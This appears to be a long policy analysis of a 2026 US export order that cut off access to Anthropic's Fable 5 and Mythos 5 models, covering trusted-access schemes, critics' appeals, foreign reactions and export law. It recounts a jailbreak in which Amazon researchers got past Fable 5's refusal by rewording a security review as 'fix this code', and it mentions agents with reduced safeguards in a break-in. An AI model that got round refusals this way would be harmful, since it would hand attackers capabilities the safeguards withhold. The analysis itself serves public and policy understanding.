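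After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but the members still had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Providers also have a commercial interest in some of these decisions. Anthropic sells a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. A competitor that wants to let its customers query Mythos can't yet apply for permission. This rule has a sound security reason, since Anthropic would otherwise be giving a powerful model to people it has never vetted. Anthropic has also offered Mythos 5 through other companies' security tools, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But a competitor can't ask an independent body to check whether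 security was the real reason in its case.

A provider can also change its own rules, so customers who rely on a voluntary policy depend on the provider to keep it. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* lists a weakening of Anthropic's safety pledge among the events that preceded the June shutdown.

In the providers' favour, Anthropic publishes what each tier unlocks, what evidence it asks for and how long a decision should take. The government has published much less about how it picks trusted partners for early access to new models. A firm that Anthropic rejects can also try OpenAI, though this helps less when both companies ask for similar credentials.

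Providers respond to complaints. Anthropic offered an alternative to its retention rule less than three months after introducing it, and narrowed the biology filter after about two. But the customers who helped design the new retention system included the largest US banks and a quarter of the Fortune 100. These companies can take a great deal of money elsewhere, while a freelance researcher who loses access to Daybreak can only reapply.

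Allowing appeals to an independent reviewer would answer much of the objection while leaving daily decisions to the providers. The reviewer could see the evidence in confidence, check whether the provider had followed its published criteria, and order a new decision. Providers could also publish how many applicants they reject, by country and company size, which would show whether small companies are rejected more often than large ones.

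Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants the government to be able to block the company's most dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so Anthropic isn't asking for the final say over them. The US government already helps review applications for Specialized Access and helped set up Anthropic's biology programme. A foreign hospital or power company that applies for the strongest tools may therefore need approval from both a private company and a government it didn't elect.

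## The case for broad access and less dependence on one provider or country

Some critics think neither the US government nor a few AI companies should have this much control over who can use a strong model. They argue that computer systems are safer when defenders can easily get good tools, and that nobody should depend on a service that someone else can switch off. People often make these arguments together, but they can lead to different demands. For example, a bank that wants to be sure of its own access might be happy for the public to have none.

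### The security professionals' appeal

On 14 June, two days after the order, security professionals led by Alex Stamos published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order, SC Media reported. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories point to the large amount of flawed software already in use. AI makes the flaws much easier to find, so defenders have to repair new code and decades of old code before their adversaries exploit the flaws. A model can't write secure code unless it recognises insecure code, so the signatories see this skill as a basic part of programming rather than an offensive capability.

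Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 shows how hard it is to separate harmful from legitimate use. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays an account by Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report. Fable 5 refused when the researchers gave it code with known flaws and asked for a security review. When they told it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are, but honest programmers make such requests all the time. Moussouris wrote that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was about half right, since Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique almost every time but causes more false alarms.

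The signatories also argued that Anthropic's models were not unique, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, among others, could do what Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do. That point counts against the order, but it also weakens their complaint that the order took the best models away from defenders, who could have switched if other models are just as good.

The two claims are more consistent with each other for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Mythos 5 could find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help, and Amazon's bypass did not unlock that ability, as Kahn notes. The order still took Mythos 5 away from defenders Anthropic had vetted, to keep a weaker capability from unvetted users. Some members of Project Glasswing still had the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine.

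There is some evidence that wide access to AI tools helps defenders. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell by roughly 47% in 2025, as AI scanning became widespread. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. The scanning tools were also weaker than Mythos, so the figure supports giving defenders ordinary AI tools more than it supports giving everyone the strongest ones, which attackers would get too.

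Axios reported in June that security experts also feared AI companies would remove defensive skills from their models to avoid punishment. That hasn't happened so far. Anthropic has since allowed the publicly available Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI has given vetted organisations models built for security work.

Stamos and colleagues' *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) sets conditions for any AI regulation, although its signatories disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all. Under these conditions, the government would base rules on scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia, make them through a democratic process, and enforce them openly. It would also give companies time to repair faults and restrict no more than public safety requires. Supporters of a statutory process want much the same, and the June order clearly failed to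 meet the conditions on rulemaking and openness.

### OpenAI's objection to approved customer lists

OpenAI's case against permanent lists of government-approved customers depends partly on its claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out a whole attack. If so, most new users add more to defence than to attack, and a short list mainly holds back defenders. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with normal work, and it would probably learn less about that from a few chosen partners than from the public.

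The company admitted that its tests could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools. Within weeks, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A model that struggles to complete an attack alone may therefore still contribute to one.

OpenAI objects to the government having a routine say in which customers get access, but not to selecting customers as such, since it decides which organisations get into its own Daybreak Red scheme. The difference may not matter much to a small security firm excluded under both arrangements.

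### R Street's argument about software

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argued that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can follow a shipment of equipment by recording serial numbers, assessing the storage site and visiting the buyer, but they have nothing to inspect when a model is hosted. Users register with an email address, without stating their nationality, and can hide their location by using a commercial VPN to route their traffic through another country. Nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

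R Street is right that Anthropic could not have enforced the rule as written, but a provider can block access to a hosted model at its servers. Anthropic cut off users worldwide within about five hours, whereas inspectors could not do the same to chips that had already been delivered. Governments can therefore use export controls to take a hosted model away from everyone much more easily than from foreigners alone. Identity checks could narrow this difference, as trusted-access schemes do for small groups, but they wouldn't stop people from forwarding the model's answers.

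Even a perfect nationality check would not have separated attackers from defenders. An IAPP contributor pointed out that the order shut out French and British defenders of critical infrastructure but did nothing about American cybercriminals.

### What other governments did

R Street also predicted that the order would encourage other countries to develop their own AI or look for other partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for home-grown AI.

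Europe starts from a weak position. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The US and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

**South Korea** is using public money to build its own model. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency joined Project Glasswing on 2 June, Herald Business reported, and lost access to Mythos ten days later. In August, Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential council on AI, warned that controls on frontier models could return at any time. He cited the June order as a reason to keep building models at home, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

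South Korea's science ministry planned to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on a model to match the world's best, The Korea Herald reported. The government's 2027 budget proposal included that sum for frontier AI, as well as 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres, nearly twice the 2026 amount (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). The National Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget on 2 December (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026).

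The June order probably strengthened this effort more than it started it. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues more generally that South Korea needs its own model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations as the US and China compete. Money Today (2026) reports that a smaller project, which supplies 256 Nvidia B200 chips for a Korean security model, responded to Mythos's capabilities rather than its withdrawal.

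South Korea would still depend on American hardware. Financial News (2026) reported that the South Korean government plans to buy 10,000 chips based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform for its frontier model. The US government could restrict later deliveries, but chips already running in Korea would keep working.

**Japan** reacted more calmly. On 16 June its minister for financial services said that a pause in Japan's access to Mythos was "not necessarily a major issue", because the country was still setting up somewhere to test it. The minister was more worried about the three days when Anthropic's new models were available worldwide, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). Tokyo had already raised this with Washington. Japan was thus asking for reliable access for its banks but was uneasy about access for everyone else.

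Eight days later, Google offered Japan's three largest banks CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches for them. OpenAI was already providing its own product, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency. The banks therefore had alternatives less than two weeks after the order, without waiting for a national model. But these suppliers are all American, so a wider US order could affect them all.

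**The European Union** was still waiting for access to Mythos when the order took effect. Anthropic had offered the model in late May to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 July, after the order had ended, the European Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, but by then there was a newer version it could not use. The order wasn't the only cause of the delay, because the two sides also spent months negotiating the terms, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* explains.

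Much of Europe's spending plan predates the order. On 3 June the Commission presented a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not settled who will pay. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

On 30 July the EU invited bids for seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). The Commission estimates that each needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At the lower figure, all seven would need at least €28 billion. The EU had adopted the legal framework for them at the beginning of the year.

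The measures most closely related to the events of June are more modest. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that includes structured access to advanced models. It is also preparing a secure platform for testing such models, due by the end of 2026. Both would help Europe use models developed elsewhere more safely, but would not replace those models.

France's domestic intelligence agency said in June that it would replace software from the US company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart made a similar change. The German Marshall Fund sees these decisions as a sign of where Europe is heading. But they concern data analysis tools, and there is no evidence that the order caused them.

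European businesses are less keen on buying local AI. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports companies' warnings that isolation leads to inefficiency. They may also have had little reason to switch quickly, since AI Frontiers expected the withdrawal of Fable 5 to cause only a modest short-term economic loss because other models could do most of the same tasks.

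### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government also fears depending on an AI company. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. In February, President Trump banned federal use of the models. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. R Street says the government had never applied this label to a US company.

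In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

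The rulings are in tension, but both could be right, because dependence on a provider can be a real danger and officials can still use that danger as a pretext to punish a critic. The concern about influence is also plausible in general. Anthropic planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users, and although it abandoned the plan, a military customer could reasonably worry about a similar change to the answers it relies on.

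But the appeals court's reasoning would apply to any company that can update or restrict a model after selling access to it, including OpenAI and Google. It would also apply to a French ministry that uses an American model, but the ministry has to worry as well about what the US government might tell the company to do.

### What open weights and national computing can secure

Downloading a model's weights removes this dependence, since nobody can withdraw the copy remotely. Companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM signed a letter supporting open-weight models. They argued that these models let organisations control their data and avoid being tied to one supplier's prices and plans, AI News reported.

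This protection weakens as the model ages. Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, and its developer then stops publishing weights, as OpenAI did after GPT-2. If the frontier keeps moving at the same pace, a user who can't find a successor will be 18 months behind a year later. The copy will still work as well as it did at first, which may be enough for summarising documents but not for finding flaws before an attacker with a newer model does.

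The user also has to run the model and protect it from intruders. People can remove a model's safeguards and circulate altered copies, which the companies that signed the letter concede are hard to trace or reverse. Because copies are permanent, a government order cannot take one away from a hospital or a criminal. The signatories reply that defenders facing attackers equipped with AI also need such models.

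Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that they would make an attractive backup for some uses, with relatively little risk because users can run them independently. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that replacing an American supplier with a European or Chinese one only moves the dependence, since those suppliers also answer to governments and export rules. In October China proposed its own export controls on some AI technology. Forrester's warning applies mainly to hosted services and future releases, because a foreign government can't recall weights that a user already has.

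| Arrangement | Who could cut it off | What the user must provide | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | The provider or its government | An account and a contract | All work that needs that model |
| Hosted models from several US companies | The US government, with a wider order | Work that can move between models | Users outside the US, above all |
| Open-weight model on a rented cloud | The cloud company or its government | Setup, updates and a second host | A gap in service during a move |
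| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Nobody at a distance | Chips, power, staff and security | A growing gap if new versions stop |
| National model on national computing | The country's own government or developer | Billions in funding and skilled researchers | Supplies of foreign chips, and possibly weaker performance |

The last arrangement is out of reach for most countries, and the German Marshall Fund considers full technological independence neither achievable nor practical as a goal. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should focus on smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. She doubts that a race to close the gap to the frontier is worthwhile if the gap is only a few percentage points. Her advice suits everyday work better than cybersecurity, where a small advantage can determine who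 finds a flaw first.

National computing capacity is useful even if a national model performs poorly. A data centre built to train a Korean or European model can also run any open-weight model, including a foreign one, and can do so the day a hosted service becomes unavailable. A government unsure whether its researchers can match frontier models therefore takes less risk by buying chips and power than by spending everything on one model.

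## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The June order depended on Commerce's claim that an export occurs when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. No court has tested this claim. If it is right, the US government may be able to require a licence before a Korean bank or a French ministry uses any American model. Otherwise, export law can still restrict copies of a model's weights, and perhaps some dangerous answers, but not ordinary use.

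### The argument in Lutnick's letter

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, letters like Lutnick's normally stay private, but Bloomberg published this one on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other power is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under that Act. That section covers foreign military intelligence.

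Both powers concern exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The letter could therefore lawfully stop an ordinary user only if four things were true:

1. The model, or something it produces, is an item that the export regulations cover.
2. Letting a person use the model exports that item or, inside the United States, "releases" it.
3. At least one of the cited powers extends to every foreign national in the world.
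4. Commerce followed the procedure which that power requires.

When BIS sent such letters about chips, nobody doubted that flying a chip to Shanghai was an export, but all four points were open to dispute with Fable 5.

### What the controlled item could be

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the regulations to all items in the United States and all US-origin items abroad, with some exceptions. An item doesn't have to be on the control list to be covered, so Commerce could act even though the list had no entry for either Claude model. But the regulations cover information only if it is "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a particular product. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not say which product Fable 5 was needed for.

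Rozenshtein considers three possible targets for a control: the weights, the model's answers, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because giving them to a foreign researcher is much like handing over a blueprint. On this theory, BIS could probably have required a licence before Anthropic's foreign staff handled the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem. But the theory doesn't cover customers, who never receive the weights. As Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

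A user does receive the model's answers. If Fable 5 wrote an exploit for a Russian intelligence officer, the exploit might count as technology for cyberattack software, which the regulations already cover. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably includes answers like this. This theory matches what officials said they feared, but it would justify a much narrower order. An answer that formats a spreadsheet isn't technology for any controlled product, so Commerce would have grounds to restrict only certain kinds of answers, much as Anthropic's classifiers already did. To justify banning all access, Commerce would have to show that the classifiers didn't work, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the two models and did not mention individual answers, according to Harvard Law Review.

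That leaves access to the running model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick extended laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to "the mere usage" of AI models. Only this reading would make the order as broad as it was in practice, and it requires that using a model count as an export.

### Whether a prompt and a reply release anything

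BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to people abroad as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Its separate deemed-export rule, for foreigners in the United States, covers only the release of technology or source code.

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the reply leaves the United States but the model's weights stay on a server there. If a cloud company ran the model in a data centre in Frankfurt, the weights would have left the country, which would be much easier to call an export. Even then, the recipient would be the data centre, not the person in Paris.

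The French engineer in Ohio, whom the order also shut out, is a different case because nothing crosses a border. If she has a green card, she isn't covered, since BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents. If she is on a temporary work visa, her use counts as an export only if Fable 5 releases technology or source code to her. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one orally or in writing. The engineer sees neither the weights nor the code. Her conversation with the model is a written exchange, but it releases technology only if the model's answers contain it.

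BIS made a similar point in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). As Harvard Law Review recounts, the agency explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access" to technology. A visitor who walks past a factory machine has not received the manufacturing process unless the visit reveals how it works.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the view that remotely using software on somebody else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

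The government could point out that, under the regulations, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to them. That weakens the opinions a little, but the restriction concerns which items the rules cover, while the opinions concern whether remote use is an export. BIS could also change its position, but a court would normally expect it to explain the change, and Lutnick appears to have assumed that BIS already had the power.

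Commerce could also cite the rule on "access information", such as passwords. Under that rule, a person who uses a password to release controlled technology needs the same permission as an exporter. An API key resembles a password, but it lets the customer send questions to Fable 5 and does not give access to the files that contain the model.

A better reply compares the model to an expert. If an American engineer explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague, that can be an export even though only words pass between them. Reddie notes that, under the order's logic, access to an AI capability becomes similar to controlled technical knowledge. A model that can teach someone to break into a power company seems closer to an engineer than to payroll software. But the engineer makes an export only when she explains something controlled, and her employer needs no licence for her other conversations.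 The comparison therefore supports controls on what a model tells people but is a poor argument for controlling every conversation.

Anthropic had another possible defence because the regulations exempt published software. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out", since Fable 5 was widely available. The defence looks weak because the public could ask Fable 5 questions but could not obtain or share a copy, and Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public at all. But if the government insisted that users never received the software, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic had exported the software to them.

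Under the exemption, a developer can fall outside the regulations by publishing a model's weights for everyone, including foreign spies, yet might need a licence if it keeps the weights private and screens every question.

If Commerce's reading is correct, Anthropic's customers have duties too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company could make a deemed export when its internal tools send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. The engineer's employer in Ohio would need to know whether any of its internal tools sent requests to Fable 5 in the background, and the citizenship of everyone who used them.

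### Copying a model through its answers

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access amounts to release because it allows distillation, the training of a rival model on the hosted model's answers. If enough answers add up to a copy, a provider that sells them is gradually handing over the model. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this danger, since it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation.

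Officials may have had this in mind in June. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) says their reported suspicion about a China-linked group included a worry that it could distil or reverse-engineer Mythos, but cautions that the account comes from a single source.

Harvard Law Review counters the argument by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly can't read. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly recover the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of such laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

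This argument is strong for the engineer in Ohio but not for the user in Paris, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so for users abroad Anthropic would have to argue that the model's output is neither the model nor any part of it.

The scale of use matters more than the analogy. If the engineer asks 40 questions a day, after a year she has 14,600 answers from Fable 5 about her own work, which would be of little use to anyone trying to reproduce the model's general abilities. A court might well accept that a group that opens thousands of accounts and asks systematic questions has extracted something the regulations protect. Commerce could use that argument to require a licence for a suspected group or for unusually heavy use. It doesn't explain why everyone else needed one, particularly as Anthropic had launched Fable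 5 with a safeguard against suspected distillation.

### Whether a rule on military intelligence can cover everyone

Even if using a model were an export, Lutnick would have needed legal authority covering every country. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with military intelligence bodies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. It does not list France, Canada or South Korea.

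The rule covers both military-intelligence end uses and military-intelligence end users. A "military-intelligence end use" means work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of a military intelligence service. Breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't obviously fit that definition. The end-user branch is more helpful to Commerce because it applies to anything intended for such a service, whatever the purpose.

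That branch also gives the government its best argument for a worldwide order. It covers these services "wherever located", and BIS can act on the risk that someone else will divert an item to them. For example, a Russian military intelligence officer could open a Claude account under a French name. If Anthropic can't tell its real French customers from the officer, every French account is a possible route to Russian military intelligence, and only a licence requirement for everyone closes every such route. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

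The rule allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports". Lutnick specified the models, but the requirement covered every foreign person, regardless of country or use. Mayer Brown calls a requirement that broad "without precedent".

The order also matched the risk badly. A spy who can pose as French can also pose as American and so avoid the order, but it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those employees on 26 June, along with the foreign staff of approved organisations, after his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios. The department could evidently judge groups of users separately, which is how BIS usually applies this kind of rule.

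When Commerce eased the order, Lutnick's text, as quoted by Semafor, lifted the licence requirement for exports of Mythos 5 "including deemed exports and reexports". The department therefore still held to its broader claim that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner in the United States uses it.

American judges often defer to the government about how serious a security threat is, so Commerce might have persuaded a court that the risk was unacceptable. It would have had more trouble justifying the letter's scope. A letter that named Chinese customers, or accounts with signs of a false identity, would have been much easier to defend under section 744.22.

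### Interim controls and the missing review

Section 4817 avoids that problem because it isn't limited to military intelligence. The statute also lists notifying a single company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control, so Lutnick was entitled to use a letter. But the section applies only to technologies the government has identified as emerging or foundational. In their June letter to him (Office of Rep. Liccardo), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they said the statute required beforehand and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

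BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's testimony in July that the letter needed no interagency review, which S&P Global reported, answered only part of this.

Kessler is probably right about section 744.22, under which BIS may simply inform a company that it needs a licence. But he didn't address the House members' question, which was how a technology becomes an emerging one under section 4817. The government could reply that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for months of public comment. That is a reasonable excuse for postponing the comments, but a weaker one for not consulting other departments, which could take an afternoon. Some security officials outside Commerce had been pressing for controls anyway, though.

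Commerce needed only one of the two powers to be valid. Section 744.22 requires few procedural steps but concerns particular countries' intelligence services, while section 4817 could apply more broadly but may require more steps. Commerce can't rely on either if using a hosted model isn't an export.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One customer, the US legal technology company Legion LegalTech, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion also had employees in Canada, so the ban would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to apply it by nationality.

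Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions. It also said Commerce had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, and it sought a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

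The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA, including its rules on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted outside its powers, which is harder than showing that an agency gave poor reasons. Legion's argument that remote use isn't an export suited this purpose because it concerned whether Commerce had any power over remote use.

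Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court decided whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane criticised Lutnick's 30 June letter, but the firm represented Legion in the dispute. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

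US courts usually won't rule on an order that no longer exists. They make an exception when a dispute ends too quickly to be litigated and the same party is likely to face it again. Legion might have argued for this exception, since the order had lasted 18 days and Lutnick had reserved the right to bring it back. But Legion had its model back, and continuing the case would have done little for its own business.

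### Where other rules draw the line

Other rules on AI and computing mostly avoid treating the use of a hosted model as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control category for the weights of certain advanced models, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown notes that the category covered the weights but not the use of a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS formally removed the category only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Controls on weights fit export law far better than controls on access to a running model, but the government had stopped enforcing its control on weights by the time the June letter restricted access.

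The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would go further than the weights rule by extending export law to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House passed it because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software, and Mayer Brown draws the same conclusion. The government could reply that Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt, and that one chamber's vote doesn't settle what an earlier statute means. That is fair, but the bill is harder to dismiss as evidence because BIS's own opinions also suggest that existing law doesn't cover remote use.

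BIS took a more indirect approach in the November rule. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in other countries, and BIS said it wanted to stop this from defeating its restrictions on shipments (BIS (2026)). The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

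The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 2,000 such chips and plans to rent half of them to a firm from Beijing. The seller needs a licence under the rule if it knows about the plan. The rule can also apply if the Malaysian company changes its plans after delivery.

BIS thus attached the licence requirement to the chips and used the remote customers only to decide when it applies, which is consistent with its old view that remote use is not in itself an export. The rule comes closer to regulating the service in one clause, which requires data centres that already provide significant computing power to such customers to get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of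 earlier remote-access deals as contestable. Since the rule concerns customers who rent computing power, it doesn't settle whether someone who asks a hosted model a question has received an export.

US sanctions offer the government a better precedent for withholding a hosted service from foreigners. The Treasury's measures against Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review points out. But the sanctions come from a different statute, which gives the president power over transactions and not just exports. That statute also forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued in its complaint that this exemption protected Fable 5. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

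China took the opposite position to the June order in its draft controls of October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies and which Beijing could still change. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer access to it through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore let a French engineer use its model over the internet, but might need a licence to install the same model in a French data centre.

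### What would settle the question

A court could decide whether remote use is an export if BIS sent another letter and somebody challenged it. But the government could end most such cases by withdrawing the letter, as happened with Legion. The court could also rule on narrower grounds, such as that section 744.22 can't cover all foreign nationals. It would then have no need to decide whether remote use is an export, and BIS could write a new letter aimed at fewer countries.

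A published BIS rule would probably be quicker. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for new items awaiting permanent classification. BIS could state which technical abilities bring a model into the category and whether remote use requires a licence, so that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have the same rule to consult. But BIS can't give itself powers that Congress withheld, so if "export" in the 2018 Act doesn't include asking a hosted model a question, a clear rule would be as vulnerable in court as an unclear letter.

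Congress can remove that doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law. The law would still have to specify which models it covers, because authority over remote access to controlled technology has little effect until BIS decides what to control. Congress could also exempt ordinary use, as China does.

Until one of these happens, a company that receives such a letter has to decide within hours whether to obey a doubtful order or risk criminal penalties. Most companies would obey and negotiate, as Anthropic did, and the legal question would again be left unresolved.

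## Whether restrictions keep dangerous capabilities from attackers

A lawful restriction can still protect nobody, because attackers may be able to do the same work with another tool. How much a restriction protects depends on the capability gain, meaning what the restricted model adds to what a person could already do with the tools that remain available.

Restricting a model has little benefit if the model adds little to the tools attackers can already get, or if few attackers would have had it without the restriction. Suppose criminals succeed in 30% of their break-ins with the best freely available tool, and would succeed in 36% with a restricted model. If only a third of them would have the model without the restriction, their overall success rate would be 32%, so even a perfect restriction would lower it by only two percentage points.

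The June order covered two models, each with one of these weaknesses. Fable 5 had safeguards that were supposed to hold back its dangerous abilities. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, according to Anthropic, but few people had access to it. Officials had reason to fear a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, because it would have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5. Nobody had found such a jailbreak by the end of June.

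### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

During the suspension, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. The researchers had also obtained one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried at least eight models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce that code.

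On this evidence, the capability gain was about zero. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout the suspension, so an attacker who wanted those results could have got them from Anthropic.

Anthropic ran the comparison, though, and it had a strong commercial interest in the result. It named the models, so an outsider with Amazon's report could repeat the work, but its announcement leaves out several things that affect the answer:

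- Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 runs and a model that finds it every time would both pass.
- It did not say whether the testers gave the weaker models any hints. Finding a flaw is much easier when somebody already knows which file contains it.
- It compared only the results in Amazon's report, which researchers had produced within days of the launch. A patient attacker might have got more out of the same technique.

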